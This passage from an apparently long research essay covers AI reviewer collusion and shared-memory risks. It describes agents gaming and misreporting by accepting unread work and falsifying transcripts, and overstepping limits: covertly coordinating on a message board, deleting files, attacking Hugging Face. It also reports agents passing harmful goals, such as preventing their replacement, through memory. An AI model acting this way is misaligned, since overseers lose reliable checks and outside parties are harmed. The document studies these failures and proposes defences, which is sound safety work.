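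On this view, herding is a reason to run discussions better. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when a correct minority can win over a group. Let c be the rate at which agents who disagree with the majority state its answer anyway, and a the rate at which those agents then adopt that answer privately. Let γ be the rate at which hearing dissent moves agents to the right answer, minus the rate at which it moves them away. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently, if c is below γ / (γ + a). With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, discussion can correct a wrong majority if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

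Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models on hidden-profile tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly made them voice more dissent and increased the gain from discussion, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. But models that reason before answering stayed above the critical rate under every instruction, because they tended to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. Switching off reasoning made discussion more useful, which is a problem for anyone who wants the most capable reviewers.

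An overseer can keep reviewers isolated and still pool their findings. Wang and colleagues tested this by having one further judge check and merge the jurors' separate findings. With the gpt-oss jury, this scored 80.3, compared with 82.3 for discussion, and cost about half as much. The method depends more on the choice of judge, and a weak one lowered the score by several points, but jurors can't sway one another. The overseer can also start a discussion after reading the separate reviews, whereas getting independent reviews after a discussion means running them again. Isolation also helps prevent deliberate collusion, though copies of one model may still coordinate on an obvious choice without exchanging messages.

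For three copies that read the same code, isolation with a good reader of their reports seems the better choice, since they have little to tell each other. The case for isolation is weaker when reviewers have different material, such as when one studies the code's history and another reads old comments. The overseer could let those reviewers exchange facts while keeping their verdicts private. The third reviewer would then learn that customers can edit the web address, without learning that the other two had already approved the change.

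## How reviewers who remember each other stop checking

The panels in those experiments judged a case and then disbanded. Reviewers who work together on many jobs, and remember how each one ended, can stop checking even if nobody suggests it or rewards them for agreeing. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which two AI agents check each other's work ten times in a row.

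In each round, called an episode, each agent does its own task, such as looking for a bug in some code or searching a database. The game keeps a raw log of every software tool they use. The agents then exchange five messages each, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, without cuts or summaries.

Each message can hold at most 200 characters, so five messages carry about 1,000, while the logs typically contain between 3,000 and 17,000. The log therefore never arrives in full, and the rule requires the agents to reject. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept anyway. The message limit causes the problem here, although an overseer might impose one as a defence. They also ran a version without the limit, in which agents can send their logs and should accept sound work.

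After the verdicts, both agents see their reward and learn which verdicts were right. Each then writes a short private note about why the episode went as it did. The note stays in that agent's memory, along with its partner's messages and everything else from earlier episodes.

A code reviewer could end up in the same position. Suppose it must read the full test output before approving a change, but its tool passes on only the first page. The reviewer rejects change after change, and each time the engineer replies that the code was fine.

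### Why accepting pays

The pair earns 10 points each time an agent accepts correct work or rejects faulty work. Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p. An agent that hasn't seen the log earns the pair 10p points on average by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting, so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half.

In the experiment, the agents solved 87% of their tasks. Accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Over ten episodes, an agent that followed the rule could expect 13 points from its own verdicts, while one that accepted everything without reading it could expect 87.

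In the earlier example, reviewers earned points for voting with the majority. Here the overseer gives points only for correct verdicts. This is less safe than it sounds, because the rule is about whether the agent had the evidence, and the points don't depend on that. More capable partners make the problem worse. If they are right 99% of the time, an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong in 99 episodes out of 100.

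An overseer could try to fix this by punishing the acceptance of faulty work more heavily. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the extra penalty would have to be in a training reward. Suppose that accepting earns 1 point if the work is sound and costs 1 + λ points if it is faulty, while rejecting costs 1 point if the work is sound and earns 1 if it is faulty. The average rewards are:

accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

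rejecting: (1 − p) − p

Accepting earns more reward unless λ is at least (4p − 2) / (1 − p). At p = 0.87 that is 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11, so the penalty for a faulty acceptance has to be about 12 times the reward for a sound one. The required λ rises to 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99. The overseer has to know p to set λ, but p differs between tasks and shifts as the model trains. A very large penalty also lets a few rare failures dominate training.

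### From a contradicted rejection to a private note

Luo and colleagues ran the game with the open model Qwen3.6-27B for ten sequences of ten episodes each. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, so the model evidently understood the rule.

The agents had a rule to reject when the raw log was missing, but they gave it up in steps. When an agent rejected without the log, feedback marked the verdict as wrong in 91% of cases. After such feedback, the agent relaxed the rule in its private note 78% of the time. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Agents that relaxed the rule in their notes accepted in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for those that left it unchanged. Overall, 58% of the rejections marked as wrong were followed in the next episode by an acceptance without the log (0.78 ×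 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.09). After an agent earned points for accepting, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

Agents became more likely to give in as their rejections were repeatedly contradicted, with the chance rising from 30% after an agent's first contradicted rejection to 83% after its third. More than half the agents had accepted without the log by the third episode, and all of them had by the sixth. Both agents accepted in 65.0% of all episodes and in 97.5% of the last four.

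The figures for the notes are rougher than those for the verdicts because Luo and colleagues used keywords to identify notes that relaxed the rule. The notes may also result from decisions as much as cause them, since an agent that was going to accept anyway might write a note to justify it.

### Taking the reward away

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono tested whether removing the reward stops agents from accepting unread work. The test used a shorter version of the game, in which each agent checks a Python function against its specification and sends only two messages. The agents were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and each played against a copy of itself.

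Cahyono let each pair play for points until both agents had accepted in the same episode twice, then saved everything both agents remembered. Copies of the pair resumed from that point under different conditions, usually for five more episodes. The experiment used 15 saved histories for each model, 45 in all, and 1,325 runs. Because every condition starts from the same histories, differences between conditions come from the change itself or from chance, not from how a pair came to collude.

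Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of the 150 episodes for each model, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log once the behaviour had started.

| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
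| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, whole memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

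Every episode began with the notice that rewards were no longer paid and that the verification rule had not changed. The notice lowered GPT-6-Luna's collusion somewhat, but in only 8 of the 15 histories, which could be chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward left the rate at 59%. A DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It seems to have mistaken accepting for the protocol.

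The penalty is a stricter test because it reverses the incentive. Each acceptance without the log now lost the agent 10 points, so accepting earned 10p − 10 on average, which is never above zero, while rejecting still earned 10(1 − p). Yet the unexplained penalty had no clear effect on any of the models. The agents may not have worked out that rejecting was better, since the advantage is only 2.6 points per episode if partners are right 87% of the time, and they had four episodes to notice it.

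That excuse doesn't apply after the audit message, which told the agent that its acceptance had broken the rule because the complete log never arrived. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, with a drop in every history, while DeepSeek's and Gemini's stayed above 80%. The incentive calculation explains why the agents began to accept, but not why DeepSeek and Gemini continued after the message.

To test whether the agents were just repeating what they had done before, Cahyono cut each history before the first joint acceptance, when it consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. The agents accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts, so they weren't just repeating their past behavior. However, agents with a history of accepting kept doing so after it was no longer rewarded.

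These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is. Cahyono saved only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might give it up more easily. The type of task also seems to matter. In a smaller test, five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they were notified.

### Replacing one of the pair

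Cahyono also tested the equivalent of rotating inspectors, by wiping one agent's memory so that a newcomer took its place under the old name.

Replacing one agent with a newcomer after the reward had stopped ended the collusion, because the newcomer never accepted unread work. But the agent that stayed kept accepting it, in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. In another run, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new and remembered nothing. The agent still accepted 73% of the time, and it did not mention the change in any of its 146 stated reasons.

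On a panel where one rejection blocks a change, a single newcomer would therefore restore the check, but under majority voting the two reviewers who stayed could outvote the newcomer every time.

When the reward continued, the collusion usually came back. The table below shows the number of runs in which the pair accepted together twice more within five episodes, alongside the number for pairs in which both agents were new.

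| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

There is only limited evidence that the old agent made the new one more likely to accept. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often beside a colluder than in an entirely new pair (49% compared with 22%). GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of their verdicts beside a colluder and 31% in a new pair, but the difference wasn't consistent across histories. DeepSeek newcomers accepted 79% of the time in both cases. Newcomers mostly learned to accept from the reward, as their predecessors had. Pairs with an old agent colluded sooner because that agent was already accepting.

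Replacing one agent with a different model usually did not prevent collusion for long. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs with mixed pairs. It was slowest to return between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, coming back within five episodes in 6 of 15 runs when the Gemini agent was the newcomer and 7 of 15 when the GPT-6-Luna agent was. With DeepSeek newcomers, which learn to collude within a few episodes on their own, it returned in 27 of 30 runs. A replacement that adapts slowly to the reward is therefore more useful than one that is only a different model.

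### Wiping all or part of the memory

After the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in all 45 histories. A full wipe also destroys useful knowledge, so an overseer would rather delete only the harmful memories.

That was difficult because removing the same part affected the three models differently. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages, and colluded much less when it lost the reasons it had given for its verdicts. For Gemini, losing the messages roughly halved the rate of collusion, while losing the reasons had no effect. DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part Cahyono removed. Collusion persisted in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part.

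Deleting the private notes had little effect on any model, which is odd given the part they play in Luo and colleagues' account. The note may matter mainly for the first acceptance. After that, the agent's record also contains the acceptance and a stated reason for it, so the note would add little. GPT-6-Luna's results fit this explanation. Deleting only the reasons left collusion at 26%, while deleting both the reasons and the notes reduced it to 3%, so the notes did sustain some collusion once the reasons were gone.

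How a pair began colluding also affected what would stop it. Five of the 15 Gemini pairs had openly agreed to accept each other's work, and the other ten had drifted into doing so without an agreement. After Cahyono deleted their messages, the pairs that had drifted colluded in 11 of 50 episodes. The pairs with an agreement colluded in 22 of 23, even though the messages in which they made it were gone. They had probably restated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

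Limiting agents' memory might be a gentler remedy than wiping it. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let each agent remember only its most recent episodes. With a memory of two episodes, no pair colluded again. With a memory of five, pairs colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that. With a full memory, they colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in each period. The agents were apparently relying on episodes in which accepting had earned points, and once they forgot those, the later unrewarded episodes weren't enough to sustain the collusion. The pilot didn't test a short memory while the reward continued, when the agents could learn again that accepting earns points.

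### Repairing the channel

The other change that worked kept the agents' memories intact and did not require anyone to catch or punish them first. Cahyono told former colluders that the character limit was gone and that they could send complete logs, then planted a fault in one agent's work in each of three episodes. The partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

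This is encouraging, but Cahyono didn't count how often the agents accepted sound work after the repair, and an agent that rejected everything would also score 0 of 45. The published settings also describe the delivery of the faulty work as scripted, which suggests that the log reached the reviewer every time.

Agents that have to send the log themselves are less dependable. In Luo and colleagues' version without the character limit, the complete log arrived for only 63% of the untrained agents' verdicts, even ignoring differences in formatting. When it didn't arrive, the reviewer still accepted in about 70 of 74 cases. Giving agents a rule they can follow helps, but somebody still has to make sure the evidence arrives.

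### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents instead of their circumstances. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward, and based the reward on the evidence available. If the full log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. If it hasn't, rejecting earns nothing and accepting loses 1 point, even if the work turns out to be sound.

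Without the log, then, rejecting is better whatever the value of p, so there is no penalty to adjust as partners improve. An agent can't do well by rejecting everything, because when logs can be sent, it earns more by getting the log and judging correctly. A simple program, rather than an AI model that the agents could persuade, decides whether the log has arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear in the partner's messages.

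The agents never saw this new evidence-based reward, which affected only how training adjusted the model's weights. They kept their memories and still saw the game's original points and its feedback that their rejections were wrong.

The training rewarded each step an agent took according to the result it influenced most directly. A private note received the reward of the agent's next verdict, so a note that led the agent to accept unread work counted against the agent. The training compared each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks. If it had scored only whole runs, an agent that rejected five times and then gave in might have scored better than most, and the training would have reinforced its one bad acceptance along with its good rejections.

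The agents also earned a reward for correct answers on their own tasks. This proved necessary because the same weights do the work and the reviewing. After a third of the training, a version without this reward solved 80.8% of its tasks in six-episode games, compared with 86.7% for the full method and 85.8% for the untrained model. It also colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for the full method.

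The full training took only 192 games of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model in ten-episode games on tasks it hadn't trained on. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, or one episode in 100. The share of verdicts in which an agent accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. The agents succeeded at 87.0% of their own tasks before training and 86.5% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

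The trained agents were still told that they were wrong, more than three times as often as the untrained ones because they rejected more, but they responded differently. They wrote notes that relaxed the rule after 32% of contradicted rejections, compared with 78% for the untrained agents, and they followed such a note with an acceptance only 9% of the time, compared with 72%. One agent responded to the feedback by planning to ask for the log in exact pieces that it could join together.

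The behaviour also persisted when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or set the message limit to 100 or 400 characters. The trained model colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent's behaviour barely changed, and it accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts.

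### What the training did for the quality of the checks

Luo and colleagues also report that the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. These figures combine the games with and without the character limit. Most of the increase came from games where the log could never arrive, in which the agents began rejecting nearly all work. They went from rejecting 5 of 26 faulty pieces to rejecting 25 of 26, but they also rejected 164 of 174 sound ones. The agents were following the rule, but their verdicts were no help in telling faulty work from sound work.

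The games in which agents could send their logs are a better measure of judgement. In those games, the agents rejected about 8 of 26 faulty pieces of work before training and 13 of 28 afterwards. That may be an improvement, but the samples are too small for a firm conclusion.

The reward only partly encourages agents to read the log carefully once they have it. At p = 0.87, an agent that gets the full log, ignores it and accepts earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points on average, while perfect judgement would earn 1. Most of the reward therefore comes from making sure the log arrives. The published percentages imply that the trained agents received the complete log for at most 16 faulty pieces of work and accepted seven of them. In the same position, Cahyono's agents caught almost every fault, but those faults had been planted in code. In Luo and colleagues' games, a copy of the reviewer had made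 the mistakes itself, so the reviewer may have been prone to the same ones.

The results come from one game, one model and pairs of agents. Luo and colleagues say the method could suit other rules, such as approving code only after its tests pass, if a program outside the agents' control can check the evidence. It doesn't suit rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. The training also needs tasks with known answers so that it can reward correct verdicts. The evidence has to be genuine. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so Luo and colleagues suggest having the tools sign their outputs or keeping logs that agents can add to but not alter.

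### Whether this is collusion

The agents arguably did nothing sinister. They had a rule that nobody could follow, instructions to maximise their reward, and repeated feedback that they were wrong. They noticed that their partners were usually right and began to trust them. A sensible employee might likewise stop checking forms for a required document that the office never issues.

Much of the evidence supports the view that the colluding agents had relaxed one rule they couldn't satisfy and weren't covering for each other. Cahyono ran further tests on ten GPT-6-Luna histories to see whether colluding agents would also misbehave in other ways. In one, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" would take 10 points from its partner. The colluding agents told the truth in all 60 cases, although they had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work involved.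 When a partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. When no messages could pass, they accepted work in only 4 of 60 cases.

Economists would not call most of this collusion either. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion between firms by a scheme of rewards and punishments. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, and to cut their prices if it doesn't. The agents in this game need no such scheme, because accepting earns an agent an average of 8.7 points from its own verdict whether its partner accepts or rejects. It therefore has nothing to gain from a deal and no reason to fear retaliation.

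Some agents still made deals. Nine of the 30 DeepSeek and Gemini pairs had openly agreed to accept each other's work, and one Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the only collusive episode after Luo and colleagues' training, an agent had decided to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". GPT-6-Luna agents also accepted 73% of the time beside a newcomer that always rejected, compared with 88% beside their old partners, and for Gemini agents the rates were 56% and 100%. This could be retaliation, or it could equally be doubt, if the newcomer's messages reminded the agents of the rule.

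For most pairs, then, the objection is right about how the behaviour starts. The two agents learn the same lesson from the same feedback without needing to coordinate. This is closer to correlated error than to conspiracy, though the common cause is the reward rather than a shared blind spot.

It is less convincing as a defence of the verdicts. If the agents had sensibly learned to judge from short summaries, they should have rejected faulty work more often than sound work. In Luo and colleagues' games with the character limit, the untrained agents rejected 5 of 26 faulty pieces (19%) and 50 of 174 sound ones (29%). Many of these rejections came from early episodes, when the agents were still rejecting everything, and 26 is a small sample. But there is no sign that the summaries helped the agents tell good work from bad, and they earned their points by assuming that their partners were right.

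The audit messages also count against the objection. An agent that had merely adapted to a badly designed rule should have changed its behaviour when it learned that the rule still applied and that it lost points for breaking it. GPT-6-Luna mostly did, but DeepSeek and Gemini mostly didn't, although copies of those two models with no memory of the earlier episodes followed the rule from the start. Cahyono similarly treats the first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation and the persistence as the problem.

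What this behavior is called matters little to the engineer who relies on the reviews. An approval is supposed to mean that the reviewer has read the full test output, and after a few rounds of feedback it no longer does. But a reviewer that rejects everything isn't much use either, and the game let the agents only approve or reject. The engineer could add a third verdict for work that a reviewer was unable to check, and not count that verdict as a mistake if the work turns out to be sound. Neither set of experiments tested this, but it would let a reviewer report the missing log instead of guessing.

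## Shared notes and message boards

In the checking game, each agent kept its notes private, but reviewers that share a memory directory can read one another's notes.

Unlike the sender of a message, the writer of a shared note may not know who will read it, or whether anyone will. The reader may be a different model with a different job and wider permissions, and usually can't reply or ask for reasons because the writer has stopped running by then. The two don't have to agree on anything either. A reviewer that would refuse a colleague's request to overlook a fault may follow the same advice in a file of team conventions.

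The effect can also come months later. If a reviewer approves a flawed change in June because of a line that another instance wrote in March, the messages from June will look innocent.

One bad note can affect many reviews. Suppose one reviewer instance in a hundred is lenient and the rest are honest. With separate memories, about 1% of reviews are lenient. Now suppose the instances all share a memory, the lenient ones always leave a note there recommending leniency, each note stays for the next 100 reviews, and an honest reviewer that finds one follows it half the time. The chance that at least one such note is present during a given review is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so about 32% of reviews will be lenient.

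### A goal left for a later agent

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent would leave a harmful goal in memory and whether an ordinary agent would later carry it out. They made the first agent misaligned by using its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to give it a goal its user would not endorse. They also kept it from acting on that goal during the session, for example by withholding a tool or permission. The agent had a memory tool, described only as a way to keep notes that survive resets.

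A second agent then started a new session with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, this time in a setting where the harmful action was possible. It inherited only the first agent's memory. Das and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second acted on it.

In one scenario, an agent that can only read files believes that a team's wiki folder is a security risk and should be deleted, and it writes this in its memory. A second agent, whose task is to save some code changes, finds the folder and deletes it, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

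There were 20 such scenarios. In the one closest to evaluation, the agent marks unsafe answers as safe. Das and colleagues rated its harm 7 out of 10, the level they use for disabling a last line of defence. In another scenario, an agent reports that a working drug has failed.

They ran each scenario eight times on each of 11 models. The pooled results exclude Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. When the first agent's prompt stated the harmful goal, such as preventing its own replacement, the agents passed the goal on and carried it out in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only the agent's values, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users, the rate was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a neutral prompt in the first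 session, no agent took the harmful action.

These rates measure how well a harmful goal can pass through memory, not how often agents have one. For each model and scenario, Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, then replayed the best one, including for the prompts about values. A separate model checked that the prompts about values contained no instruction to pursue the goal or save it, but the 18% rate still comes from prompts selected because they worked. The differences between models may also partly reflect how well the search worked on each.

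The second agent's behaviour is more worrying for anyone who uses evaluators, because nothing in its own prompt was misaligned. Models that seldom passed on a goal themselves often acted on one that another model had written. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol took the harmful action in 2 of 8 runs when it had also played the first agent, and in all 8 when Gemini 3.6 Flash had played that role. Das and colleagues found similar increases in 12 combinations of models and scenarios. In most of these, the second model acted nearly every time when the researchers put the note in its memory themselves, so the main obstacle had been getting the first agent to write it.

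A test of a reviewer with an empty memory is a poor guide to how it will behave after it reads its predecessors' notes. Replacing the reviewer with a more capable or better-behaved model may not help if the new model inherits the old memory.

Das and colleagues also tested whether the harmful note would lose its effect as later notes accumulated. For ten model-scenario pairs, they ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. These sessions could add to the memory but not delete from it. The memory grew substantially in eight of the pairs, and in five of those the harmful action stayed near its maximum possible rate through all 100 sessions.

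The three exceptions were the most harmful scenarios in this test. In one, the note seems to have been lost among about 59 kilobytes of other notes. In the other two, an agent in a later session noticed something was wrong. One of these agents added a warning: "The prompt in memory is malicious. Do not attempt." The harmful action did not persist after that. Shared notes can therefore carry corrections as well as bad advice, though agents seem more likely to correct a note whose harm is obvious.

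In 53% of the successful runs where the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, nothing the user could see showed the second agent's action. The agents were not careful about when they acted, however. They attempted the action in 72% of runs when the circumstances suited it, but also in 32% when they didn't, such as when a permission was still missing or a detector was running. An overseer who logs failed attempts might catch some of these.

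### Auditing the notes or removing the memory

An overseer can have another model, an auditor, read each note before it enters the shared memory, or can remove the memory tools. Das and colleagues compared these defences on a separate selection of 156 scenario-model pairs, so the results are not comparable with the 58% and 18% above. The goal was passed on and carried out in 71% of runs with no defence, 34% with an auditor, and 11% with the memory tools removed.

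The auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw only the text of each note and discarded notes it judged adversarial. It looked for signs such as orders addressed to a future session or unverifiable claims. In the full set of runs, it reduced the success rate for openly harmful goals, such as copying a model's weights to an outside machine, from 48% to 14%. It was less effective on goals that were wrong only in context, such as softening an email that the user wanted sent word for word, where the rate fell from 68% to 40%.

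The notes in the second group often read like ordinary policies or lessons learned. A code reviewer's note might say that access warnings in one part of the code are usually false alarms. That could be a useful lesson, or it could lead the panel to miss the invoice flaw, and the wording is the same in both cases. An auditor would have to check whether the earlier warnings were false. The overseer could keep a link from each note to the reviews it was based on, so that an auditor could check them even months later.

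An auditor that catches half the bad notes prevents less than half of the lenient reviews, because one remaining note can be enough to make a reviewer lenient. In the earlier example, such an auditor lowers the chance that the shared memory contains a bad note from 63% to 39%, and the share of lenient reviews from 32% to about 20%. Clearing the memory after every ten reviews would lower that share to about 3%, but it would also erase the useful notes, as memory wipes did in the checking game.

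Das and colleagues removed the memory tools but let ordinary files persist between sessions. The first agents wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions, giving the file a name that suggested a handover document or a list of standing practices. The second agent then had to find and open the file while doing unrelated work, and it usually didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios but acted on it in only six. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on goals in 15 scenarios with the memory tools and in none without them. Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed on goals in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with the tools.

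The 11% could be an underestimate, since Das and colleagues reused the prompts from the memory experiment instead of searching for new ones. It could be especially unreliable for code review, because a reviewer's job is to read files. A note in the code repository would be much more likely to reach the next reviewer than a file in a rarely used folder. Removing the memory tool would protect a review panel only if the reviewers also couldn't write anywhere that later reviewers look.

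Das and colleagues suggest checking, before an agent acts, whether its current task justifies the action, and training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. They did not test either idea. Both seem well suited to evaluators, which could treat a note as a reason to look at something but never as a reason to skip it.

### The message board at OpenAI

AI agents at OpenAI created a shared channel that nobody had intended them to have. These agents were being trained and tested, not serving as evaluators, and many of them used the channel to look for ways around a check. Their case still shows how notes between agents with no prior contact can turn into organised cooperation.

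Two detailed accounts came out in August 2026: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access and free use of its models for the analysis but did not otherwise pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

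The channel began in May, during training. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach and guessed that another agent elsewhere might have it. It left a note in a store of software packages that many agents used, asking for the file with the words "upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this one and leaving their own.

OpenAI found that agents in training had also left notes in shared systems for other reasons, often as reminders to themselves or to test how something worked. When other agents found these notes, they sometimes inferred that they were not alone and could collaborate there. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

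On 6 July, after agents had broken into the package store and overloaded it, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. New test runs started the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating through the store again, and that night one of them started what became the main board. None of them could have read the old notes, but according to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to use the store this way during training.

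The test that began on 7 July measured how well agents could exploit known flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably unintentionally impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. METR classified the entries automatically and found about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 that coordinated work. The agents also shared passwords, software and ways to cheat on the test.

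At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent gave it a file of its findings. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the second agent.

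Some agents put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of agents. METR saw a few explicit trades of favours, but agents usually helped without asking for anything in return. Overseers who rely on competition between evaluators shouldn't assume it will happen.

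The board also helped a mistake spread. After reading a paper about the test, agents concluded that an AI grader would check the record of their actions for cheating. They already had an illegitimate way to produce the right answers, so they put most of their effort into making cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They also warned new arrivals about the grader, which closely resembles herding because each newcomer could treat the others' belief as established. On other matters, agents used the board to correct each other. When one wrongly predicted when their computers would next reset, others soon refuted it.

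Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the cases it saw were small tests. An evaluator that relied on those records would still have been using evidence that the agents under test had learned, and taught one another, to alter.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of the agents on the board took part, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to join, and another limited what it did, but this was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

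It is hard to say how much of this the board caused, because there was no comparison group of similar agents without a board. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets might have misbehaved anyway. But participation in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent posted that another agent's way into the company's systems worked, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Some of the earlier experiments also needed one agent to take a risk and another to read the result, so no agent could have done them alone.

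The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. METR also had so much data that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

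Agents on the board also could not be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could confirm they came from the same author as earlier ones. At least 19 agents posted keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures might help reviewers who share a notes file, but a signature shows only who wrote a note, and in Das and colleagues' experiments the problem came from the writer. One agent on the board also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

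OpenAI's staff noticed the board before the attack. On 27 June, people responding to a security alert linked it to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the board's significance in early July. The messages were readable, but that did little good until someone with the authority to stop the test understood them.

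### The wiki

OpenAI's agents used a public website in a similar way. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, summarises a report titled *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The report describes 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. This happened in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were apparently supposed to look things up on the web, with access to read it but not write to it. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results, and shared ways around their restrictions. The researchers say this let them cheat by using other agents' work. A grader that counted agreement between such agents as support for an answer could count one agent's guess many times.

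Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because OpenAI intervened. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". There is less published evidence about the wiki than about the July board. The posts record what agents told one another, but not how often they acted on it or what they would have done without it.

### A library that spread both an exploit and a warning

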